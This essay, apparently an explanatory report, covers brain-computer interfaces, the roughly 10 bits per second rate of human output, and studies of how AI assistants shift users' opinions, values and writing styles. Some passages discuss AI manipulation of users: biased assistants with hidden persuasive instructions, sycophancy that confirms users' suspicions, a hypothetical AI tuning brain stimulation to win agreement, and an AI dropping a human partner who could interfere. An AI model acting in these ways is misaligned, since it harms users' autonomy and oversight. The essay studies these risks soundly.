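Another developer, Synchron, threads its device through a blood vessel to avoid opening the skull, but its signal is weaker. Merge Labs wants to avoid placing anything in brain tissue. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of $252 million for the company's first funding round. The company grew out of a project at Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that built an ultrasound device for imaging the brain. Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to "transmit and receive information" with methods such as ultrasound.

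Ultrasound can reach much deeper and wider than an electrode. But existing ultrasound imaging detects changes in blood flow, which follow the activity of neurons by a second or more, and this is presumably one reason for the molecules. Merge Labs' announcement in January set out aims but included no measured communication rate. The word "transmit" means that the company wants to write to the brain as well as read from it.

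### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed nearly a century of measurements and estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. On this basis, they dispute the assumption in Musk's case for a brain interface that people have far more to send than their thumbs can type.

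Their method is to count the different things that a person could do next, ignoring variation that makes no difference to the task. An advanced typist manages two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count toward the information conveyed, because it doesn't change the text. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one string out of 1,024.

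A person who produces 10 bits per second would produce 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, in an eight-hour day. High-definition video takes about 5 million bits per second, according to Zimmer (2024) in The New York Times. At that speed, the day's output would take about 0.06 seconds to send.

The same arithmetic can be used to compare implants with hands and voices. The figures below assume five characters a word and one bit a character, and ignore errors. The slowest word rate comes from two paralysed people who typed with a BrainGate implant (Scientific American, *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*).

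| Way of communicating | Reported speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, implant | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Typing, BrainGate implant | 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Attempted speech, Stanford implant | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Attempted speech, Neuralink implant | 75 words a minute | 6.3 |
| Attempted speech, San Francisco implant | 78 words a minute | 6.5 |
| Expert typing by hand | 120 words a minute | 10 |
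| Clear speech to an audience | 160 words a minute | 13 |

The implants have improved a great deal, and going from almost nothing to 75 words a minute is an enormous gain for someone who cannot speak. But a healthy person who switched to one would communicate more slowly.

Tests with a cursor give higher scores. In 2017, three people with earlier implants scored between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. Neuralink says that able-bodied people score 8 to 10 with a mouse, and that one of its participants passed 10 within a week. In these tests, the computer lights up a square on a grid and the user clicks it. On a grid of 1,024 squares, each correct click counts for about 10 bits, so one correct click a second scores about 10 bits per second. The computer chooses every target, though, while a real user would also have to decide where to click.

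Paradromics, a competitor, says in *Think Fast* that its device exceeds 200 bits per second. The company obtained that figure by playing sequences of tones to sheep and working out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. This is a reasonable test of how much a device can record, but it doesn't measure how fast an animal or a person can decide what to communicate.

### Critics of the estimate

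Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It lists speech at 39, although their calculation from words gives 13. Much of that difference depends on whether one counts sounds or words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words. At 39, the eight-hour total would be 140 kilobytes instead of 36, which is still a tiny amount of data.

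According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking might have much higher rates. This matters less for telling an AI what to do, since people don't need to report how they keep their balance, than for proposals that use brain signals as a reward, because developers might want to measure unconscious reactions.

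Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, makes two objections in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The first is that a slow message can need a fast recording. A speed camera takes a detailed photograph of a car to capture a number plate that fits into a few bytes, and an implant may likewise have to record millions of bits to recover the ten that matter. The second is that people care about more than the result. Angle imagines a game in which the player throws a basketball at the left hoop after seeing a cat and at the right hoop after seeing a dog. Each throw expresses one bit, but someone who only said "left" to a robot would miss all the fun of playing.

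Angle sells high-capacity implants, so he has a financial interest in the answer, but both points are good. They justify better electrodes for people who have lost movement or sight, but neither shows that a healthy person would have more to say to an AI.

### Whether a faster link would help

An implant could speed up communication if thoughts form quickly and the body is slow to express them, but not if the limit is in the brain. Zheng and Meister test this with blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. One record-holder took about 5.5 seconds to study a cube that could have been in any of 2⁶⁵ arrangements. That is 65 bits of information, taken in at about 12 bits per second with hardly any movement. Competitors spend about as long studying the cube as solving it, whereas studying should be much faster if the hands were the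 bottleneck.

Zheng and Meister call the contrary belief "the Musk illusion". They argue that a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and so feels able to have them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to bypass the limit.

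Jiang is more cautious. All the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. Whether one exists is an empirical question, but Jiang doubts that an implant could produce gains of several orders of magnitude. A cube-solver chooses a face to turn a few times a second, and the hands, spinal cord and sense of touch control the rest of the movement. An implant could carry out each choice faster and more reliably, but the user would still need time to form the next choice and would still have to confirm it.

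The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar objection to faster input in *Superintelligence* (2014). The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so a screen is a high-capacity link that needs no surgery. More data would not make people think faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved. Those parts include most of the brain, and replacing them would amount to building an artificial intelligence, which could run just as well outside the body. Bostrom also doubted that brains could exchange ideas directly, because each brain represents them differently. Xie and Alanwar (2026) give the same order of magnitude for the eye's data rate in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. They describe language as a shared codebook that lets people communicate even when they have different concepts behind the same word.

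As niplav points out, Bostrom's chapter concerns brain interfaces as a route to superintelligence, and does not ask whether they would make an AI safer. niplav's own objection, that a faster AI would soon cancel a constant speed-up, is about safety, and the time this would take is easy to work out. If an AI's speed doubles every D years and an interface makes its user k times as fast, the AI cancels the gain after

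D × log₂k years

Zheng and Meister assume that computing power doubles every two years. At that pace, growth in computing power would match a doubling of human speed in two years, a tenfold gain in less than seven and a hundredfold gain in about thirteen.

This argument assumes that the gain is constant. Musk expects interfaces to keep improving by orders of magnitude, and people might keep up with AI if their useful output rose at the same rate. The 10-bit limit rules this out, because better electrodes do not make a person decide faster. Anyone who rejects the limit therefore has reason to reject niplav's conclusion, or at least to postpone it. A temporary gain could also be worth having if the devices arrived at the right time. niplav adds that the same interfaces would speed up the people making AI more capable, so safety researchers might gain no relative advantage.

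More fundamentally, 36 kilobytes may be enough. At the typist's rate, a person could write 57,600 words in eight hours, the length of a short novel, and describe a great many of their values. They would run out of things they could put into words long before they ran out of bandwidth. The AI would also have to care about what it had read. A fast link helps most with real-time supervision, such as stopping an agent before its next action.

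### Who wrote the reply

Since people produce so few bits, the obvious way to get more done is to let the AI supply the rest. Neuralink demonstrated this in October 2026 with Kenneth, a participant who has had ALS for seven years. Phoenix's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) says that he imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running on Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, took over the screen and opened YouTube. Engineers had moved into his home for 72 hours to build this and seven other features. Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink, insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) also covers the demonstration, including a phone call he made by thought.

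Phoenix explains the appeal of using an agent. With a cursor, a task may take dozens or hundreds of small commands, and the user has to watch throughout. With an agent, the user gives a one-sentence request and the AI works out and performs the steps, with no extra electrodes. But the user also decides less. A ten-word request carries about 50 bits. Suppose it leaves open a hundred small questions, such as which website to use, each with two reasonable answers. The agent's choices then supply 100 bits and the user's request 50. This hardly matters for playing a video, but an agent that answers letters or manages money makes choices the user may care about.

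AI can also help with single movements. A common arrangement mixes the user's command with the AI's guess:

v = (1 − α)v(user) + αv(AI)

where α is the AI's share of control. Suppose the user pushes left with a strength of 10 while the AI, having guessed wrong, pushes right with the same strength. If α is 0.3, the cursor moves left at 4. If α is 0.7, it moves right at 4, and the user cannot get it to go left until the AI revises its guess.

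In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested AI assistance for an interface that used electrodes on the scalp. With an AI copilot, a paralysed participant hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times his previous rate. He could also move blocks with a robot arm, which he could not do without the copilot. Everybody agreed on what counted as success in these tasks, so the help was clearly useful. But the tasks could not show what happens when a user wants something the copilot does not expect. Angle thinks that handing most control of movement to a copilot comes "at the cost of agency", and he would accept it only as a stopgap.

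The problem is more acute when the AI supplies words. Bradford Smith, the first Neuralink participant with ALS, can type with his implant, but too slowly for easy conversation. Antonio Regalado reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that Smith was using Grok to draft replies. When a friend asked for gift ideas for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith picked the chatbot's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, which he thought was creative and funny.

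It is hard to say who wrote that joke. Choosing one of three drafts takes log₂3, or about 1.6 bits, while a 50-word reply contains about 250. By that count, Smith would have contributed less than 1% of a typical reply. The count is unfair to him because he could have rejected all three drafts or typed something else, and managers regularly sign letters their assistants wrote. The reply would probably pass Jiang's test, which is that a person should be able to recognise the words as their own and confirm them.

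Confirmation is an imperfect test, though, because a person can confirm only what the AI offers. Writing an alternative by implant is slow, so people will often accept a draft that is nearly right. Smith would reject a reply that offended him, but he might well accept one that was a little blander or more cheerful than he would have written. If he did so several times a day, his friends would get to know a slightly different man. This drift is a projection, since his case doesn't show whether it happened. Anyone who writes with a chatbot could drift in the same way, but an implant makes it more likely because writing an alternative is more tiring.

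### Signals into the brain

For write access, the steps run in reverse. A sensor or program produces a signal, an encoder converts it into a pattern of pulses, and electrodes deliver the pulses to neurons. The person then feels something, or some unwanted activity stops. In a 2021 experiment by Sharlene Flesher and colleagues, a paralysed man used a robot arm whose fingers sent signals to the touch area of his brain. With this artificial sense of touch, he took about half as long to grasp and move objects as he did without it. In some implants, an algorithm already controls when to change a person's brain activity. Jiang cites implants that detect the start of an epileptic seizure and stimulate the brain to interrupt it, and others that adjust stimulation for Parkinson's disease from moment to moment.

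Restoring sight has been harder. When Zheng and Meister wrote, after decades of electrode implants in the eye, every recipient remained legally blind, and the main companies had abandoned the business and their patients. Neuralink is developing a visual implant called Blindsight. According to HardverFokusz.hu, Musk says the engineering is ready and awaits approval from regulators.

None of these devices is designed to change what a person wants, but stimulation can do so by accident. In 1999, French doctors described a woman with Parkinson's disease who became profoundly sad within seconds after they switched on one electrode. She wept and said she no longer wished to live, then recovered within about a minute and a half after they switched it off. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man who had a stimulator to treat his obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months into treatment,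 he developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music, which he had never cared for, and the passion faded whenever the stimulator's battery ran down.

Stimulation can affect choices too. People normally slow down when choosing between two options that are close in value. Michael Frank and colleagues found in *Hold Your Horses* (2007) that patients receiving deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease slowed down when the stimulator was off but not when it was on.

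The most dangerous effect would be one that feels like the person's own decision, and two older findings come close to this. In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), the physiologist José Delgado described a patient who turned his head whenever current reached a certain spot in his brain. The patient considered the movement his own and, when asked why he had moved, gave reasons such as looking for his slippers or hearing a noise. Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated the parietal cortex of patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients felt a strong desire to move a hand or foot. With more current, they believed they had moved, although their muscles had remained inactive.

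Electrical stimulation can produce a mood, a taste, hasty choices, or an urge that seems to come from within, though several of these effects have been shown in only one patient or a handful. The researchers did not use stimulation to install a chosen opinion or describe a way to do so. A political view or a loyalty presumably depends on a pattern of activity that spans much of the brain and differs from person to person. Jiang similarly argues that copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else would not produce a pianist, because the pattern would not fit the other person's hands, senses and experience.

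The projected danger requires less precision than this. An AI that could read a person's reactions and adjust their mood might learn by trial and error which settings made them agree to things. A slight lift in mood whenever they considered one option could be enough, and they might explain the choice to themselves as readily as Delgado's patient explained the slippers. niplav argues that brains have little defence against this. People have always faced manipulation through speech, but nothing in human history prepared neurons for hostile signals applied directly to them. Limiting the AI to a few bits of information and a few brain regions would make the link less useful, and it might not help because brain regions are so interconnected.

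No experiment has tested that argument. The obvious remedy is to withhold write access. niplav accepts that a read-only link would prevent this kind of takeover, although the AI would still learn about human psychology more quickly. Jiang compares a high-capacity reader to a probe that picks up information a system leaks as it works. In a person, that information could be a feeling they have not yet reported or an action they are about to cancel. An AI with that information and a screen could change what it displayed until it got the intended reaction. It would then be influencing the person through what they see, as chatbots already can.

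## How working with AI changes people's judgements and values

Hundreds of millions of people already write, argue and make decisions with an AI through an ordinary screen. How they work with it and come to rely on it is the best available evidence on which side's judgements and values move towards the other's, and psychologists have begun to measure these changes.

In nearly all their experiments, the model's parameters stay fixed, so only the person can change in a lasting way. This matters for the comparison with intermarriage because the experiments can show how far people move towards a fixed model, but not which side would move further if both could learn.

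### Opinions that shift during writing

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The assistant had hidden instructions to favour social media for one group and criticise it for another.

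People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for its position. Their opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers.

Psychologists often express such a difference as an effect size, d, which compares it with how much individuals vary:

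d = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

Here d was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. At a d of 0.2, the average person in the AI group scores higher than about 58% of the comparison group. The shift is small, but the task took only about six minutes.

Laziness explains part of what people wrote, since those who finished fastest followed the assistant most. But people who spent four to six minutes on their posts also tended to favour the assistant's view, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. A more serious weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues didn't record participants' opinions beforehand. They asked afterwards what participants had thought before, and the assistant seems to have slightly shifted even those recollections.

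A later study from the same research group addressed this problem. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose AI assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer on a five-point scale to its position than those who wrote unaided. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had less effect.

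In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased AI assistant moved from their earlier position towards the AI's, while the comparison group did not move. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift. Most people with the biased assistant thought it was reasonable and balanced. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The experiments measured only short-term effects.

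Williams-Ceci's team does not know why the opinions shifted. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, or infer from their own words what they must believe. They may also find the AI's arguments easier to recall. *Reactive Writers* (2026) gives some support to this last explanation. It describes how suggestions appeared just as people were working out what to say and influenced which ideas felt natural to pursue next. News organisations have a similar influence when they choose which issues to cover. The evidence in *Reactive Writers* is not strictly causal, but it fits an odd result from the first Cornell experiment, in which opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who read the suggestions but accepted none of the suggested words.

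One proposed safeguard is to tell people about an AI's values before they use it. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people who first saw an overview of an AI's supposed values relied on its suggestions less. Most of the suggestions were neutral towards those values, so people seem to have become warier of the assistant in general. But if reading a suggestion is enough to shift an opinion, accepting fewer of them may not help much.

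### How a slight human bias grows in a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments in which people and AI influenced each other, though at different stages. Glickman and Sharot first showed 50 people sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

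Next, a new group of 50 people did the task with the network. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with it, 56.3% while working with it (d = 0.84), and 61.4% in the last part of the session. They gave each answer before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

People whose partners were other humans showed no significant increase in bias. This was partly because the human partners were less biased than the network, but it also mattered whether people thought their partner was a human or an AI. When Glickman and Sharot presented the network as a human, participants still learned its bias, but more slowly. When they presented human answers as an AI's, participants learned a bias, which had not happened when the same kind of answers were labelled as human.

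Glickman and Sharot trained the network on answers of different quality and showed that it exaggerated the original bias because the human answers were inconsistent.

| Answers the network learned from | "More sad" in those answers | "More sad" from the network |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 50% | 51% |
| Correct, except for 3% switched | 53% | 53% |
| Given by people | 53% | 65% |
| Random, with a slight lean | 53% | 100% |

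In the last row, the faces contain no information about the answers. A network that output "more sad" at random 53% of the time would match the answers in 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50.2%, of cases. If it always output "more sad", it would match 53% of them. Training rewards matching, so it pushes the network towards always giving the majority answer, even when the majority is slight.

The same thing might happen to values. People's moral judgements are inconsistent too, and an AI trained on them might turn a mild preference into a rigid one and then pass it on to its users. Human values would then carry over, but in a form that the people they came from might not accept. This is a projection, since the judgements about faces had a correct answer and Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once.

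People's judgements can also improve when they move towards an AI's. In another of their experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After people worked with an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points, their estimates were too high by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 (d = 0.28). With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 (d = 0.32). The two algorithms influenced people equally, but participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more. Questions about values, unlike estimates of moving dots, often have no agreed answer to check against, so people would find it harder to tell whether an AI was improving their judgement or distorting it.

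Glickman and Sharot also asked a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. In an experiment with 100 people, those who briefly viewed these pictures chose a White man from six faces as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time beforehand and 38% afterwards. People who viewed abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. It is unknown whether any of these effects outlast the session.

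### Whose ways the AI spreads

An AI's outputs derive from what people have written, drawn and photographed, so someone whose views move towards an AI's may be moving towards other people's views. For example, people already thought of financial managers as White men before Stable Diffusion depicted them that way.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) compares how AI suggestions affect Indian and American writers. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short pieces in English: one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Slightly more than half received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the others wrote unaided.

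To compare the essays, Agarwal and colleagues had a language model convert each into a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were. The similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it (d = 0.44). Because this score is the same in both directions, it can't show which group's writing had changed. They therefore compared Indians who had AI with Americans who did not, and then the reverse. AI moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing (d = 0.22) more than it moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12). This imbalance resembles transmission bias, which favours one partner in a mixed couple.

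The change affected how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. A simple program could tell Indian emails from American ones 83% of the time when people wrote unaided, but only 60% of the time when they wrote with AI. The emails contained no festivals or national dishes for the AI to replace, and corrected grammar did not explain why they became more alike. In the essays, one unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while a writer with AI mentioned lights, sweets, family gatherings and "joyous celebrations".

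Preferences changed less than style. The AI always suggested Christmas first as a favourite festival, but 14% of Indians chose it with AI and 12.5% without, a difference too small to be significant in groups of this size. No Indian participant settled on the first celebrity the AI suggested. However, three Indian essays written with AI mentioned sushi, while none written without it did. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether anyone's values changed. They used a questionnaire about values only to confirm that the two national groups differed.

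The human origin of AI text is therefore only partly reassuring. One human group's ways might survive in an AI and displace another's, and humanity would then not be a single side in the merger. Training can also distort what people supplied, as it did with the judgements about faces.

### From opinions to values

An opinion can change while the values behind it stay the same. Someone who comes to favour standardised testing may care about poor children as much as ever but have read an argument that tests help them. A changed value would last and would affect their decisions in many other matters.

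The experiment that comes closest to testing values is in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026). Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept the conversation off morality. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below.

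For acts that participants first rated at 7.5 on average, the rating fell to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 about two weeks later, when 47 of the participants returned. For acts first rated at 3.2, it rose to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 people had given such low ratings. Ratings barely changed after conversations with the neutral chatbot. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

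Teng and colleagues put the overall difference between the two chatbots at d = 0.18 immediately after the conversation and d = 0.41 two weeks later. They say the effect strengthened, but this is doubtful, because the later ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones and the gap on their own index of persuasion grew only from about 11 percentage points to 13. The persistence is still notable, because in earlier work they cite, people who had conformed to other humans drifted back within about three days.

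The chatbot may not have caused all of the change, because it always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because the acts discussed in them had average ratings near the middle from the start. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but a chatbot that sometimes pushed people towards the extremes would have been a better test. Participants' views on how severely to punish the offenders changed much less consistently. Somebody who had come to care less about fairness would probably want to punish unfairness less, so the participants may have changed their minds about a few cases while keeping the principles they judged them by.

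A laboratory chatbot instructed to persuade is also unlike most chatbots. To study ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, employs several of the researchers. To protect privacy, they had Claude models classify and summarise the conversations. In tests, more than 95% of the models' classifications came within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, which is a fairly loose standard.

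The team looked for conversations with the potential for "disempowerment", meaning that they could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might badly distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The risk was highest where people's values were most involved. At least moderate potential of some kind was present in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

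In some conversations, users asked Claude to judge their partners, and it used words such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". Others had it write entire romantic exchanges, including instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Some who sent these messages later came back with regrets, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their regret is evidence of harm, but also that their own standards had survived, because they noticed that the messages didn't fit them.

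Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that went against users' values in 0.018%. They found no case where someone's value judgements had demonstrably been distorted. However, their method could detect this only if the user recognised the distortion and said so in the same conversation. A person whose values had changed would see nothing to complain about, just as a Norse settler's grandson had no reason to regret speaking French. The absence of cases is therefore very weak evidence that values are not changing.

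The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same people would have fared better with advice from friends. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but the people who submit ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

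### Flattery as apparent convergence

Chatbots also adapt to their users by picking up their tone, taking their side in quarrels and finding merit in their plans. This can look like an AI adopting human values.

In some of the writing experiments, the model readily adapted to the writer. Jakesch and colleagues assigned GPT-3 one side of a debate, but its suggestions began to support the writer when the writer argued strongly for the other side. To keep GPT-3 on its assigned side, they had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave Indian suggestions once the text supplied an Indian context, but it suggested pizza or sushi again when the next Indian participant started an essay on food.

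What a model writes depends on its parameters, θ, and on the text it is currently working from, c:

output = f(θ, c)

A user's opinions enter the model's context, c, but do not change its parameters, θ, and c is gone when the conversation ends unless the product keeps notes. If a landlord and a tenant each ask the same model about rent control, its answers may support each person's view. If the model had adopted the landlord's view, its answer to the tenant would have opposed the tenant's.

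Agreement can have a lasting effect if developers later train the model on users' ratings. Suppose that 50 landlords and 50 tenants each give a thumbs-up whenever the model agrees with them. Fifty ratings reward support for rent control and 50 reward opposition to it, which cancels out, but all 100 reward agreeing with the user. Through training on these ratings, the human partners would change θ, but they would pass on only their liking for agreement and none of their views on housing.

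Sharma and colleagues found something close to this in practice. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Developers often train chatbots using a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like. One trained to rate helpful, honest and harmless answers highly still sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on short-term preferences may be the cause, but add that people may have a robust desire to defer.

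Flattery from an AI also changes the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to repair it than people who used a less flattering one. The flattering AI mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason. People also trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

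When the conversations with Claude distorted a user's picture of reality, it was usually because the AI had endorsed the user's suspicions, and seldom because it had made something up. The user would mention a suspicion, the AI would confirm it, and the user would build on that. By the end, the two might agree completely on a conspiracy that the user had only half believed at the start. Agreement between a person and an AI therefore doesn't show that the AI has adopted the person's values, or even that the person has kept them.

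### The extended mind

So far, this section has treated the person and the AI as separate parties that influence each other. But in "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside the body.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is good, recalls it. They argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga. If we say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, we should say the same of Otto, even though his belief was stored in his notebook. In their view, a process that we would call thinking if it took place in the head should also count as thinking when it takes place elsewhere.

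Clark and Chalmers counted an object as part of the mind only under certain conditions. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what it says without checking. Each entry is also there because he once endorsed it, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this condition was necessary. They even thought that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might play the notebook's role for the other.

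Critics reply that something can be closely connected to a thinking process without being part of it. This fits a common distinction between tools and true enhancements, which Erler and Müller (2025) describe in *AI as IA*. A calculator is a tool because it does hard multiplications for us without making us better at mathematics. Erler and Müller note that the extended-mind thesis may challenge this view.

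A chatbot on a phone is always at hand and easy to consult, and some users trust it without checking. But it lacks the past endorsement that Otto gave the contents of his notebook. Otto put everything in the notebook himself, whereas a company trained the chatbot and can replace it overnight. If past endorsement is necessary, most of what a chatbot supplies is not part of the user's mind. If it is unnecessary, an AI can become part of someone's mind even when its contents come from elsewhere and serve another party's interests. A biased assistant's view of school testing would then count as the user's own belief as soon as the user relied on it.

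The thesis could therefore make merging much easier, since it would require no implant, but also much less useful as protection. Otto can trust his notebook partly because it has no aims of its own, whereas a powerful AI might have aims, and calling it part of the mind would not remove them.

### Co-regulation as a safeguard

In the position paper *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) start from the extended-mind tradition and treat the person and the AI as one system. They argue that AI has been moving from a tool to a social partner and then to a part of the self. They draw on a theory that AI now acts as a "System 0", which selects and arranges information before a person starts to think about it, whether quickly and intuitively (System 1) or slowly and deliberately (System 2). If so, people who try to control an AI from outside do so with judgement it has already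 influenced.

As an alternative, Gutoreva and colleagues propose "cognitive co-regulation", in which the person and the AI constrain each other. People keep responsibility for goals, moral judgement and context, while the AI searches for patterns and explores possibilities. The system should show its sources and how uncertain it is, let users compare sources, and prompt them to check when the stakes are high. Gutoreva and colleagues object to "unstructured delegation", in which the AI gradually takes over evaluation as well without anyone deciding that it should, but not to people handing work to an AI, even if they lose some skills as a result.

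Gutoreva and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that an AI has no real intentions. They reply that its effects on human thinking matter either way. The second is that existing rules for supervising automation are enough. They think these rules fail once an AI carries out long tasks and alters the strategies its supervisor relies on. The third is that real coordination requires partners who share goals and adapt at a similar pace. They respond that people often coordinate well with unequal partners, such as an expert with a novice. That reply is weak where values are concerned, because an expert and a novice can both learn from the experience and usually want the same result.

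Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework. The experiments on writing suggest that people will find it difficult to do their part of the regulation. They can't regulate an influence that they don't notice, and in the Cornell experiment even those who had been told about it resisted it no better. Williams-Ceci has suggested that interfaces that interrupt people at the moment of influence might work where advance warnings failed, but her team has not yet tested this.

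The AI could also do more of the regulating. Erler and Müller describe two proposals for AI moral advisers. One would work out what a person's stated values imply in a given situation. The other would question the person, as Socrates did, and leave the conclusion to them. The questioning adviser seems safer because the person does more of the thinking, though its choice of questions would still influence what they thought about.

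Co-regulation is also hard to measure. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest using the mutual information between a person's decisions and an AI's, which is how much you can learn about one from the other. But mutual information is the same in both directions. Suppose the two make a series of yes-or-no decisions, with each answer equally likely. The mutual information is one bit per decision whether the person always copies the AI or the AI always copies the person. A high score could therefore mean that the two are close partners or that either one has been completely absorbed by the other.

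They also suggest measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions, which would at least identify anyone who accepted everything. To find out whose positions had changed, researchers would need to record those of both the person and the AI at the start, as the Cornell team did for its participants, and then test each alone after months of working together.

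## Whether the human part would be kept

Even a partnership in which the person kept their own judgement might not last. A partnership is stable only while neither partner would do better alone, and there are two reasons to think that a capable AI would. First, once AI exceeds people at a task, a human partner slows the work, and rivals without one win. Second, an AI whose aims differ from its partner's gains by removing someone who can interfere. niplav makes both arguments briefly. They rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

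### The competition argument

The competition argument needs four premises:

1. AI becomes better than people at the tasks that decide which groups prosper.
2. A person who stays in the process then adds less than they cost in time, money and mistakes.
3. Groups with and without a human part compete for the same customers, money or territory.
4. Nobody stops AI-only groups from forming.

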